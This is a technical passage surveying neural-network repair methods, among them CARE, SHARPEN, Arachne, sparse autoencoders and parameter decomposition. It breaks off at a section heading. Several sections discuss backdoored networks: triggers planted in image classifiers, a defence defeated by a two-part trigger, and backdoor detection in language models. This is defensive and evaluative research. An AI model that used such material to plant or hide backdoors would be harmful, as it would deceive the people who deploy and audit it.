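CARE, the tool of Sun and colleagues, uses interventions to choose which neurons to repair. For a variable that is either on or off, the usual measure is the average causal effect, E[*y* | do(*x* = 1)] − E[*y* | do(*x* = 0)], where E is an average over inputs. Most neurons take a continuous range of values, so CARE instead defines the causal attribution of neuron *x* as

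E[*y* | do(*x* = β)],

where *y* measures the defect. Its definition depends on the property that the network violates:

- For unfairness, *y* is the difference between the network's outputs for two people who differ only in a protected feature such as gender.
- For a backdoor, *y* is the output for the attacker's chosen class.
- For a safety requirement, *y* is the output for the desired answer.

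The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Check whether the network violates the property.
2. For each hidden neuron, fix its value at β, run a sample of inputs, and average *y*.
3. Sort the neurons and take the top 10%.
4. Search for new weights for those neurons with particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far. The search minimises a weighted sum of the violation and the error rate.
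5. Check the property again, and report an error if accuracy has fallen by more than 3 percentage points.

The formula gives each neuron a number for every value of β, but step 3 needs a single score per neuron. Sun and colleagues do not say which values of β they use or how they reduce these numbers to one score, so a user has to look in the published code.

The choice affects which neurons rank highest. Suppose *y* averages 0.5 in the unmodified network. Neuron C has no effect on *y*, so its curve is flat at 0.5. Neuron D's curve rises from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.8 as β goes from 0 to 1 to 2. Ranking by average height puts C (0.5) above D (0.4), although C does nothing. Ranking by the distance between the highest and lowest points is more sensible, since it gives D a score of 0.7 and C a score of 0. It also avoids a problem with safety requirements, where a high *y* is good and ranking by height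 would therefore pick out the neurons that support the right answer.

### The income example

Sun and colleagues illustrate CARE on a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The network has five hidden layers and 139 neurons in total. Sun and colleagues require the probability of a favourable prediction to differ by at most 1% between women and men, a limit they say is probably too strict for real use. The network failed this test, with a difference of 1.30%.

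CARE needed 120 seconds and about 12,400 samples to score the neurons. A few stood out, such as the 11th neuron of the third hidden layer. CARE selected 13 neurons to repair, and the search stopped at its 17th iteration, after ten without improvement. The gap between women's and men's rates of favourable predictions fell from about 1.3 to 0.70 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.86.

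Sun and colleagues measured fairness on sampled inputs whose features they assumed to be independent. In such a sample, gender can affect the prediction only through the gender input, so disconnecting that input would reduce the gap to zero. They do not report this baseline. In real data, gender may correlate with other features, such as hours worked, and a network can use those features to treat the groups differently.

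### Results on three kinds of defect

In six tests on three networks, CARE reduced unfairness by 28% to 99%, with an average of 61.9%, and accuracy fell by at most about 3 points. An earlier method by some of the same researchers reduced unfairness by 45.1%.

To test CARE on backdoors, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers of traffic signs, handwritten digits and clothing to respond to a small white square in the corner of the image. CARE lowered the attack success rate from over 98% to less than 1% on all three, and accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point. On two other networks, CARE reduced attack success by 99.9%, while NNRepair, a constraint-solving method, reduced it by 19.3%.

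The safety tests used three ACAS Xu networks, each violating a different requirement. On 10,000 violating inputs per network, CARE reduced the violation rate from 100% to 0.65%, 0% and 0.01%. It caused no violations on 10,000 other inputs that the network had handled correctly. PRDNN, which computes repairs by linear programming, removed 97.4% of the violations, compared with 99.6% for CARE, but disturbed correct behaviour slightly less.

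The backdoor figures are weaker evidence than they look. Sun and colleagues planted the trigger themselves but assumed that the person repairing the network would not know it, so they used an existing technique to reconstruct a trigger from the network. They then measured attack success with the reconstructed trigger, which does not look exactly like the original. A repair could block the reconstructed trigger while the original white square still worked, and the published figures would not show this. The search also minimised attack success on the same test images used for the final measurement. The repair therefore passed the removal test but was not properly tested for generalization.

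### Does the choice of neurons matter?

Sun and colleagues repeated the repairs with neurons chosen in other ways. The table shows averages calculated from their results for each network. "Loss" is the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons chosen by | Unfairness removed | Loss | Backdoor success removed | Loss | ACAS Xu violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 62% | 1.5 | 99% | −0.1 | 99.8% |
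| Gradient | 74% | 17.8 | 27% | 0.2 | 36% |
| Random choice | 74% | 11.8 | 6% | 2.3 | 24% |
| No selection (all weights) | 68% | 20.1 | 36% | 0.4 | 74% |

On backdoors and ACAS Xu, the ranking clearly found neurons where a short search could succeed. The search over all weights ran only as long as CARE did, so it might have done better with more time.

Fairness is different, because changing random neurons reduced unfairness more than changing the ones CARE selected. A network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this measure, so a large reduction in unfairness can mean that the network has become less accurate. CARE's ranking improved accuracy here.

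Sun and colleagues argue that gradients reflect statistical correlations, and that CARE finds causes. But a gradient is the effect of a very small intervention. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BDefects4NN*, use a formula that makes the connection explicit. If *F* is the network's output and *a* is a neuron's activation, the effect of silencing the neuron is

|*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*, *a* ← 0)| ≈ |*a* × ∂*F*/∂*a*|.

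The approximation can be poor. Suppose the output is ReLU(*a* − 3). When *a* is 4, silencing the neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the formula gives an effect of 4 × 1 = 4. When *a* is 2, the gradient is 0, so the formula gives 0, although setting *a* to 5 would raise the output to 2. Full interventions are more accurate for changes of this size.

The comparison in the table does not isolate this advantage. The gradient method used the output for the favourable class, whereas CARE used the defect measure *y*, which for fairness is the difference in output between two people. CARE may have done better because it measured a more relevant quantity.

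### What a strong effect leaves open

An intervention can put the network into a state that no real input produces. A ReLU neuron never outputs −3, so its effect at that value is irrelevant to any failure. Limiting β to values that the neuron takes on real inputs helps, but CARE holds the neuron at β for every input. A neuron that detects cats then stays active on photographs of ships, a combination that the later layers may never have received in training. One way to stay closer to normal behaviour is to copy the neuron's value from another run of the network, as causal tracing does in language models.

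Fixing a neuron's value also makes its incoming weights irrelevant. In the triangle network with the made-up second layer, the "not a triangle" output is 0.1 times the activation of the long-edge neuron. Under do(*x* = β) it is 0.1β for every input, whether the incoming weights are the learned 1.02, −0.76 and −1.04 or random. A neuron that has learned nothing useful therefore has the same curve as one that works, unless the range of β comes from the activations that each neuron produces. The curve shows how strongly the rest of the network responds to the neuron, and this response can be strong without any defect.

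The same problem affects the measure for backdoors. Sun and colleagues allow CARE to average the output for the attacker's class over clean inputs. If that class is "stop sign", neurons that correctly detect stop signs will have a large effect on that average. Comparing each neuron's effect on inputs with and without the trigger would help distinguish backdoor neurons from ordinary detectors.

### Neurons that hide each other

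Redundancy can make a responsible neuron look harmless. Suppose a network has two classes, and a trigger activates neurons E and F, which each add 6 to the output for the attacker's class. That output is otherwise 0, and the output for the correct class is always 2. With both neurons active, softmax gives the attacker's class a probability of 0.99995. Silencing either neuron alone lowers it only to 0.982, but silencing both lowers it to 0.119, and the network then answers correctly. Each neuron has an effect of about 0.018 when tested alone, although together they account for 0.881.

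Activating a neuron on a clean input does find the pair. Activating E alone raises the probability from 0.119 to 0.982. Silencing a neuron tests whether it is necessary for the error, and activating it tests whether it is sufficient.

The activation test fails when several neurons must be active together. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) defeats ABS, a defence that searches for a single neuron that produces the attacker's class when activated. The paper uses a backdoor that needs both a yellow triangle and a red square in the image. Silencing one of the necessary neurons would have stopped that attack.

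The two tests can give different results about which parts of the same model matter most. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies both to language models, using features (directions in a model's internal state) instead of single neurons. For a backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers, suppressing one feature reduced attack success by 96%. A different feature was best at producing the behaviour without a trigger, and did so on 89% of clean prompts.

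Testing neurons in pairs would catch E and F, but the number of pairs grows quickly with network size. The income network has 9,591 pairs of neurons, and the traffic-sign network, with 107,595 neurons, has about 5.8 billion. Finding larger redundant groups would take even more tests.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause deals with redundancy by letting the tester hold other variables at chosen values. With F held at zero, silencing E corrects the error, so E counts as a cause. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) base a repair method on this definition in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They apply it to the inputs and outputs of a learned component in a larger system, so the method identifies which behaviour to change but not which neurons. Ahmad (2024) intervenes on paths through the hidden layers in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability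 of Neural Networks*, which can capture interactions that tests of single neurons miss.

### Counterfactuals and Shapley values

CCBR (Counterfactual Causality-Based Repair), published by Liu, Du and colleagues in 2024, builds on the same causal framework as CARE. According to Vares and Johnson's short review, *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025), CCBR uses counterfactuals to trace faulty neurons, then adjusts them with NSGA-III, an evolutionary search that balances several goals.

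A counterfactual is the answer the network would have given on a particular input if a neuron had taken a different value. Computing it for each input keeps the failing inputs separate, whereas an average over all inputs can mix them with photographs of ships. Redundancy remains a problem if the method changes one neuron at a time, because F still produces the error when E is silent. Vares and Johnson report that CCBR improved security and fairness, but that it requires heavy computation, sometimes lowers accuracy and may not work on larger models. They also note that causal repair has no standard benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether CCBR is better than CARE.

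Shapley values, which Data Shapley uses for training examples, can also divide responsibility among neurons. In the redundant pair, whichever neuron becomes active first raises the probability by 0.863, and the second adds only 0.018. Averaged over both orders, each neuron gets 0.44, so neither looks harmless. Exact Shapley values take too much computation for a large network.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, which uses an approximation called Deep SHAP. Deep SHAP compares the network's activations with reference activations and passes the difference in output backwards through the layers, treating each non-linear step as a straight line between the two states. If E and F are both inactive in the reference, it also gives them 0.44 each.

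In its backdoor experiments, SHARPEN computes these values for the same triggered image in the attacked network and in a clean copy, and scores each neuron by the absolute difference. An ordinary detector of the attacker's class should have similar values in both networks, so it should score low. This is a reasonable way to avoid mistaking a strong effect for a defect, but it requires a clean copy, which an engineer could simply use instead of repairing the attacked network. Sun, Chen and colleagues created the attacked network by training the clean one for ten more epochs on data that included triggered images, so some of the differences may come from the extra training and not the backdoor.

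They also reran CARE and measured both tools on test images not used in the repair. The table shows the results for a backdoor triggered by a visible patch of pixels. Changes are percentages. The paper gives times once per network, and they cover both localization and repair.

| Network | CARE: attack success | CARE: accuracy | CARE: seconds | SHARPEN: attack success | SHARPEN: accuracy | SHARPEN: seconds |
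|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | −97.9 | −13.4 | 509 | −99.1 | −0.6 | 32 |
| ResNet18 | −100 | −5.6 | 589 | −99.9 | +7.0 | 28 |
| VGG16 | 0 | −2.7 | 39,867 | −99.8 | −11.3 | 181 |

CARE reduced accuracy much more here than in its own evaluation. On VGG16, which processed larger images, it ran for about 11 hours and left the backdoor intact. Localization took most of that time because CARE tests every neuron separately, whereas Deep SHAP scores a whole layer in one backward pass. SHARPEN removed the backdoor from VGG16 but substantially reduced its accuracy. These results come from the developers of a competing tool, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

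Deep SHAP calculates contributions without setting any neuron to a new value, so the causal evidence comes from the repairs. Sun, Chen and colleagues repaired the highest-ranked neurons, the lowest-ranked neurons and a random selection of the same size. On VGG13, these repairs reduced the success of the patch attack by 99.1%, 0.05% and 0.5% respectively. On an income network, they reduced racial unfairness by 90.8%, 16.7% and 36.4%. In CARE's own comparison, repairing random neurons also helped much more with fairness than with backdoors. Unfairness may be spread over more of the network than a planted backdoor, so a short list of suspicious neurons would describe it less well.

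## Choosing between neurons, directions and larger units

CARE and SHARPEN both produce a list of neurons to repair, but a neuron that contributes to a failure can also contribute to many correct answers. A feature is a property of the input that the network's activations represent, such as a floppy ear. Suppose neuron 1 is active on 10 photographs that contain feature F, all of which the network gets wrong, and on 40 that contain an unrelated feature G, all of which it gets right. If all 50 answers depend on neuron 1, silencing it can correct the 10 wrong answers but make the 40 right ones wrong.

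A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names, and adds that this is not necessarily a training failure.

### More features than neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how such neurons can arise. They trained very small networks to store *n* features in a smaller number of hidden values and then recover them. Each feature is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The hidden values are *h* = *Wx*, and the reconstruction is

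*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Training minimises the squared error for each feature, weighted by an importance that the researchers assign.

A network with one hidden value, no bias and a ReLU on its outputs can store two features using the weights *W* = (1, −1). If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8, the hidden value is 0.8. The sums before ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns the second into 0, so the reconstruction is exact. The second feature works the same way with the signs reversed. Reconstruction fails only when both features are present. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.5 give a hidden value of 0.3, and the network outputs 0.3 and 0. If each feature appears independently in 5% of inputs, both appear in 0.25%. A network that used its hidden value only for the first feature would miss the second in 5% of inputs.

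Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It did not occur in networks without ReLU, or when every feature was present in every input. In those cases the network kept only the most important features. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. Five equally important features, each present in 5% of inputs, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. The share of a dimension that feature *i* receives is

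*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²,

where *W*ᵢ is the feature's direction and *Ŵ*ᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The share is ½ for two features that point in opposite directions, and ⅖ for each feature in the pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear which of these results would carry over to real networks. Later work has found that superposition is not the only source of polysemantic neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, cites a mathematical demonstration that random starting weights can produce them even when there are more neurons than features. The survey also reports that the early layers of language models hold many features in superposition, while the middle layers include neurons dedicated to single high-level features. The damage from silencing a neuron may therefore depend on its layer.

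### Removing a direction instead of a neuron

For example, a layer might have two neurons whose activations can be negative. Feature F adds (1, 1) to their activations and feature G adds (1, −1), so neuron 1 has an activation of 1 when either feature is present alone. In the next layer, one neuron detects F by computing half the sum of the two activations, and another detects G by computing half the difference. Each affects the answer only if its result is above 0.6.

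Silencing neuron 1 turns F into (0, 1) and G into (0, −1). Both readings fall from 1 to 0.5, so the network loses both features. An engineer can instead remove the direction (1, 1). For a direction *u* of length 1, the new activations are

*h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*.

With *u* = (1, 1)/√2, F becomes (0, 0). G is at right angles to *u*, so it stays at (1, −1). The change fixes the 10 failures and breaks nothing.

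In two dimensions, a third feature can't be at right angles to both F and G. Suppose feature K adds (1, 0). Removing the direction of F leaves (0.5, −0.5), so K loses half its strength, and the later layers can no longer distinguish it from a weak G. If *c* is the cosine of the angle between two features, removing one feature's direction leaves the other with 1 − *c*² of its strength. In the pentagon, removing one feature leaves its two neighbours with 90% of their strength and the two features on the far side with 35%. If two features point in opposite directions, removing one deletes both.

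### What an engineer can change

The table shows six kinds of change applied to the same 10 failures and 40 correct answers. The last two rows assume the method has found the right features.

| Unit | How to find it | Cost of finding it | Failures fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | silence or mutate each layer | few units to test | 10 | 40 |
| Convolution filter, in place of neuron 1 | score it like a neuron, averaging over the image | fewer units than neurons | 10 | 40 |
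| Neuron 1 | hit spectrum, gradient or intervention | many units to test | 10 | 40 |
| Weight from neuron 1 to the neuron that reads F | gradient or trial change | far more units than neurons | 10 | 0 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature (1, 1) | train a second network on the layer's activations | training for each layer | 10 | 0 |
| Parameter component that reads F | train a decomposition of the weights | training for the whole network | 10 | 0 |

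A convolution filter applies the same weights at every position in an image, so silencing it removes its output at every position. Elhage and colleagues report that many early units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, cleanly detect features such as curves, and that polysemantic units become more common in later layers. Filters may therefore be more specific targets in early layers, although this evidence covers only what they respond to, not the effects of silencing them.

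The single weight works well because the neuron it feeds responds only to F. Setting the weight to zero halves the neuron's input from F and does not affect G. If the receiving neurons are also polysemantic, one weight can help connect many pairs of features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this weight superposition in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They consider it a central problem for understanding a model's weights in general, not just its behaviour on one example.

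### How specific are layers and neurons?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested specificity by silencing the parts of a model that matter most for one task and checking whether other tasks suffered as much. They used five language models and six tasks, including addition and science questions. They silenced attention heads, which move information between words, and whole feed-forward blocks in one set of experiments, and individual neurons in those blocks in the other. The models have 234 to 1,188 of the larger parts and roughly 229,000 to 350,000 neurons.

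Li and Subramani ranked the parts with two methods. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a part's activation between two versions of an input by the average gradient between them. RelP replaces the gradient with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. They selected the top 10% of parts for each input, then kept those selected for at least half of a task's inputs. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they silence its parts, minus the average loss when they silence the parts for each other task.

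| Parts silenced | Ranking method | Specificity gap (percentage points) | Typical share of an input's parts that recur across the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

Silencing a task's large parts therefore did about as much damage to other tasks as to that task. Neurons were much more specific, but few recurred from one input to the next, so a repair computed from one failing input may miss the neurons behind a similar failure. The two ranking methods also agreed on only 16% of the neurons that either chose for a task. These experiments break abilities that the models have, so they measure side effects better than the chance of fixing an error.

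Other evidence supports working with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". About 200 neurons reproduced the choice almost perfectly when the researchers fixed the others at their average values. Fixing those 200 instead almost completely removed the model's preference for one form over the other.

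The researchers also asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. Changing one neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. This is strong evidence that the neuron has a causal role, but the test did not measure its effect on unrelated questions. Even the circuit for one question about Dallas had 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 by hand.

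### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the feature directions themselves. It is a second network that approximates the activations *x* of one layer by

*x̂* = *b* + Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,

where each *d*ⱼ is a learned direction and each *z*ⱼ is the strength of that feature. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λΣⱼ|*z*ⱼ|, and the second term keeps most strengths at zero. To remove a feature, an engineer subtracts *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ from the activations and leaves everything else, including the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If *z*ⱼ is zero whenever the feature is absent, this leaves a feature in the opposite direction intact, unlike removing the whole direction.

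*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that many discovered features are substantially more monosemantic than neurons, and that some influence a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders for small models take a moderate amount of compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each autoencoder. At that rate, one autoencoder for each of the 26 layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B would take about 310 hours.

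Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%. Almost all the features they found were the most common ones. This is a serious weakness for fault localization if failures come from unusual inputs, because the autoencoder may have missed the responsible feature.

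Researchers compared normal autoencoders on real language models with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. In one test, they edited a fact, such as moving Paris from France to Japan, and checked that other facts about Paris stayed the same. The restricted version scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72.

That comparison is less damaging than it seems. The directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starts, but a direction at that limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction. When the random directions were fixed, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning the directions did help. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

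Sparse autoencoders have also done badly in other comparisons. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts, simple methods beat them at detecting a concept and at steering a model's output towards it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple baselines could match sparse autoencoders at spotting poor-quality data and misleading correlations. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

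*Position* (2025), a paper that accepts the negative results, argues that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody has specified in advance than to detecting known ones. An engineer with an unexplained failure needs that kind of discovery. A few interventions have succeeded, such as removing bias from a classifier, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that each of these studies examined a single example in detail.

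Direct evidence that autoencoder features are more specific than neurons is weak. Li and Subramani repeated their experiment with features from Gemma-2-2B and found an average specificity gap of 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. The features recurred across inputs only slightly more often than neurons did.

Choosing a better unit also does not remove the need for causal tests. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prompted a model with "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Silencing the feature ranked first by a statistical score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while silencing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but the pattern held more widely. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, the gradient correctly predicted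 whether silencing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases where there was an effect, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions based on correlations.

In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), researchers tried to correct a language model's errors by setting hazard-related features to the average strength they had when the model correctly detected a hazard, or to twice that strength. They concluded that the methods they tried could not correct the errors, even though the model's internal representations were nearly perfect. Strengthening a feature that carries the right information does not guarantee that the model will use that information.

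### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations. In the two-neuron example, the weights into the neurons that read F and G form a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). This matrix is the sum of two others, one with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0), and one with rows (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5). On a photograph that contains only G, the first of these contributes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Deleting the first matrix removes the influence of F and leaves G intact. This repair changes the network's own weights, whereas editing an autoencoder feature usually means running the autoencoder alongside the network.

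Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train components to have four properties:

- They add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Removing any combination of the others leaves its output for that input almost unchanged.
- Each component is simple.

The third property makes specificity part of the training. The method enforces it by searching for the combination of removals that does the most damage. An earlier version by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), used random removals and was tested on toy models. They developed it because the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings.

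The 2026 method decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Its components split single concepts less often than transcoders did. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates what a layer computes. The researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, which they describe as a proof of concept. They chose which behaviour to change, so the edit does not show that the method can find the cause of an unexplained failure. The model is also small, with less than 1% as many weights as the one in which Arora and colleagues traced neurons.

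## Searching for new values of a few weights

Deleting a weight repairs a network only if the network performs better without it, and often the weight needs a different value instead. Nobody can work out by hand which values for a dozen weights will correct one error without causing others, so search-based repair tries many combinations and keeps the best. CARE and SHARPEN, by Sun, Chen and colleagues, do this for the neurons they rank. Arachne does it for individual weights, and the later tools NeuRecover and RepTran build on Arachne.

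### How Arachne chooses the weights

The first version of Arachne, from 2019, considers only the weights that feed the last layer. Sohn and colleagues reasoned that a change in an earlier layer would affect more of the network's answers. For each weight, Arachne computes the gradient of the loss on the failing inputs and the forward impact, *oᵢ* × *wᵢⱼ*, which is the activation of neuron *i* multiplied by the weight that connects it to output *j*.

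Arachne first keeps the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each failing input. It then takes the Pareto front of these, the weights that no other weight beats on both numbers.

When the last layer uses softmax and the loss is cross-entropy, the gradient has a simple form:

∂*L*/∂*wᵢⱼ* = *oᵢ* × (*pⱼ* − *yⱼ*).

Here *pⱼ* is the probability the network gives class *j*, and *yⱼ* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.40 for "cat", 0.55 for "dog" and 0.05 for "ship". Neurons Q, R and S have activations of 4, 3 and 1. The table shows made-up values for some of their weights.

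| Weight | Size of gradient | Forward impact | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q to "cat", 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.4 | yes |
| Q to "dog", 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | yes |
| R to "cat", 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | yes |
| R to "dog", 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.9 | no, Q to "dog" is higher on both |
| S to "dog", 1.2 | 0.55 | 1.2 | no, Q to "dog" is higher on both |
| Q to "ship", 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | yes, unless the first cut removes it |

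The last row shows that without the first cut, a weight with a large forward impact would reach the front even though it barely affects the choice between "cat" and "dog".

### Moving a swarm of candidate patches

Arachne then looks for new values with particle swarm optimization. Each particle is one candidate patch, a list of values for the chosen weights. A particle at position *x* with velocity *v* moves according to

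*v*′ = χ(*v* + *U*₁(*b* − *x*) + *U*₂(*g* − *x*)) and *x*′ = *x* + *v*′,

where *b* is the best position that this particle has visited and *g* is the best that any particle has visited. *U*₁ and *U*₂ are random numbers between 0 and φ, and χ = 2/(φ − 2 + √(φ² − 4φ)) damps the movement. Sohn and colleagues set φ to 4.1, which makes χ about 0.73.

One weight in the triangle network is 0.1. Suppose a particle is at that value with zero velocity, and 0.1 is the best value it has visited, but another particle has visited 0.2, which works better. If *U*₂ is 2, the velocity becomes 0.73 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.146 and the particle moves to 0.246. This is past 0.2, so the swarm also tests values beyond the best one found so far.

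In the standard algorithm, φ is the sum of the two upper limits, so each random number would go up to only 2.05. Arachne's particles are therefore pulled twice as hard on average, and Sohn and colleagues limit their velocity to help the swarm converge.

The swarm has 100 particles and runs for at most 100 rounds, stopping early after ten rounds without improvement. The starting positions are random draws from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of all the weights into the last layer, and they do not include the trained values of the chosen weights.

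### Scoring a patch

To score a particle, Arachne puts its values into the network and runs a set of failing inputs and a sample of passing ones. The score, or fitness, is

(*N*_fixed + 1)/(*L*_fail + 1) + (*N*_kept + 1)/(*L*_pass + 1).

*N*_fixed is the number of failing inputs that the patch corrects, *N*_kept is the number of passing inputs that stay correct, and the two *L*s are the losses on the two sets. Sohn and colleagues used 200 passing inputs and one or five failing ones. The table gives the fitness for invented losses, and its last row uses a larger set of failures for comparison.

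| Failing inputs | Patch | *L*_fail | *L*_pass | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 2.0 | 0.10 | 183.1 |
| 5 | fixes 3, breaks 3 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 182.2 |
| 5 | fixes 5, breaks 0 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 187.3 |
| 5 | fixes 0, breaks 0 | 2.0 | 0.07 | 188.2 |
| 500 | fixes 300, breaks 60 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 275.7 |

The patch that fixes three inputs and breaks three others scores lower than the unrepaired network, because at these losses each fix adds about 0.56 to the score and each break subtracts 0.91. An engineer may want that ranking. But the score also ranks a patch that fixes nothing and slightly lowers the loss on the passing inputs above one that fixes all five failures, which defeats the purpose of the repair.

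With 500 failing inputs, the unrepaired network still scores 183.1, but the search now favors a patch that breaks 60 of the 200 passing inputs because the patch scores higher. The swarm does not start from the trained values, so it can also end on a patch that scores below the original network. An engineer should compare the two before accepting a patch.

### What the first version repaired

The evaluations often measure the repair rate, which is the share of failing inputs that a patch corrects, and the break rate, which is the share of passing inputs that it causes to fail.

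Sohn and colleagues stopped training three networks early, at 85% to 87% accuracy on the training data. They gave Arachne one misclassified training image at a time, in 30 runs per network. It repaired the image in 20% of runs on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 63% on German traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10. With weights chosen by the gradient alone, the success rate was 33% on traffic signs and 23% on CIFAR-10. Changing randomly chosen weights never repaired an image.

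In a second experiment, the researchers targeted the most common CIFAR-10 error, cats labelled "dog", using five such images. These errors fell by 27.5% across the training data and by 21.3% on test images. The next table shows the results for all test images, averaged over 30 runs. In the table, retraining means five more epochs on the same five failing and 200 passing images.

| True class | Arachne: fixed | Arachne: broken | Retraining: fixed | Retraining: broken |
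|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 89.8 | 5.7 | 200.1 | 3.9 |
| Dog | 13.2 | 50.9 | 33.2 | 92.0 |
| Other eight classes | 3.2 | 41.2 | 315.7 | 356.1 |
| Total | 106.2 | 97.8 | 549.0 | 452.0 |

Arachne mostly shifted the decision boundary between cats and dogs, and it gained about eight correct answers overall. Retraining gained about 97 and corrected more than twice as many misclassified cats, but it changed answers in every class. The better choice depends on whether someone has to re-examine every changed answer. Sohn and colleagues call their own retraining method too simplistic, since 205 images are very few to train on.

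They also tried to repair a fully trained CIFAR-10 network 20 times in a row, targeting one newly found error each time. Fifteen attempts succeeded, but accuracy on 5,000 unseen images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%. This fits their view that a patch rebalances what the network has already learned without adding anything new.

### The journal version

A journal published a heavily revised version as *Arachne* (2023). The matching preprint, *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, first posted in 2019), describes the changes:

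- Arachne now considers the weights of every layer. The forward impact of an earlier weight includes the gradient from the neuron it feeds to the network's output.
- It divides a weight's gradient and forward impact on the failing inputs by one plus the same quantity on an equal number of passing inputs, so weights that matter mainly for failures rank higher.
- Differential evolution replaces the particle swarm. It builds a candidate by adding a scaled difference between two existing candidates to a third, and keeps the result only if it scores at least as well as the candidate it would replace.
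- In the new fitness, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 1/(1 + loss). The scores of the failing inputs count α times, and α is normally 10.

The new version of Arachne, tested on three common errors in each of five image classifiers, removed 61.3% of the targeted errors on unseen images. Apricot, an earlier tool that combines weight adjustment with retraining, removed 10.2%. Each repair took Arachne 2 to 23 minutes and Apricot 1.6 to 9.6 hours, even though Sohn and colleagues had shortened Apricot's training.

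The higher repair rate comes with a larger loss of accuracy on another class. With α at 10, a patch for cats misclassified as dogs raised the accuracy on cats by 40 percentage points and lowered it on dogs by 37. With α at 1, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on cats and fell by 3.8 on dogs.

The same trade-off appears in a fairness test. Before repair, a classifier that guessed gender from photographs was wrong on 13.2% of women and 2.7% of men. After repair, it was wrong on 11.5% of women and 5.6% of men. Since the data contain about three and a half times as many men as women, the repair added roughly six errors on men for every error it removed on women.

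The preprint's text gives an incorrect break rate of 0.3% for repairs of random CIFAR-10 errors. Its results table gives 3.1%, which agrees with the change in accuracy reported beside it.

### What the comparison with random weights proves

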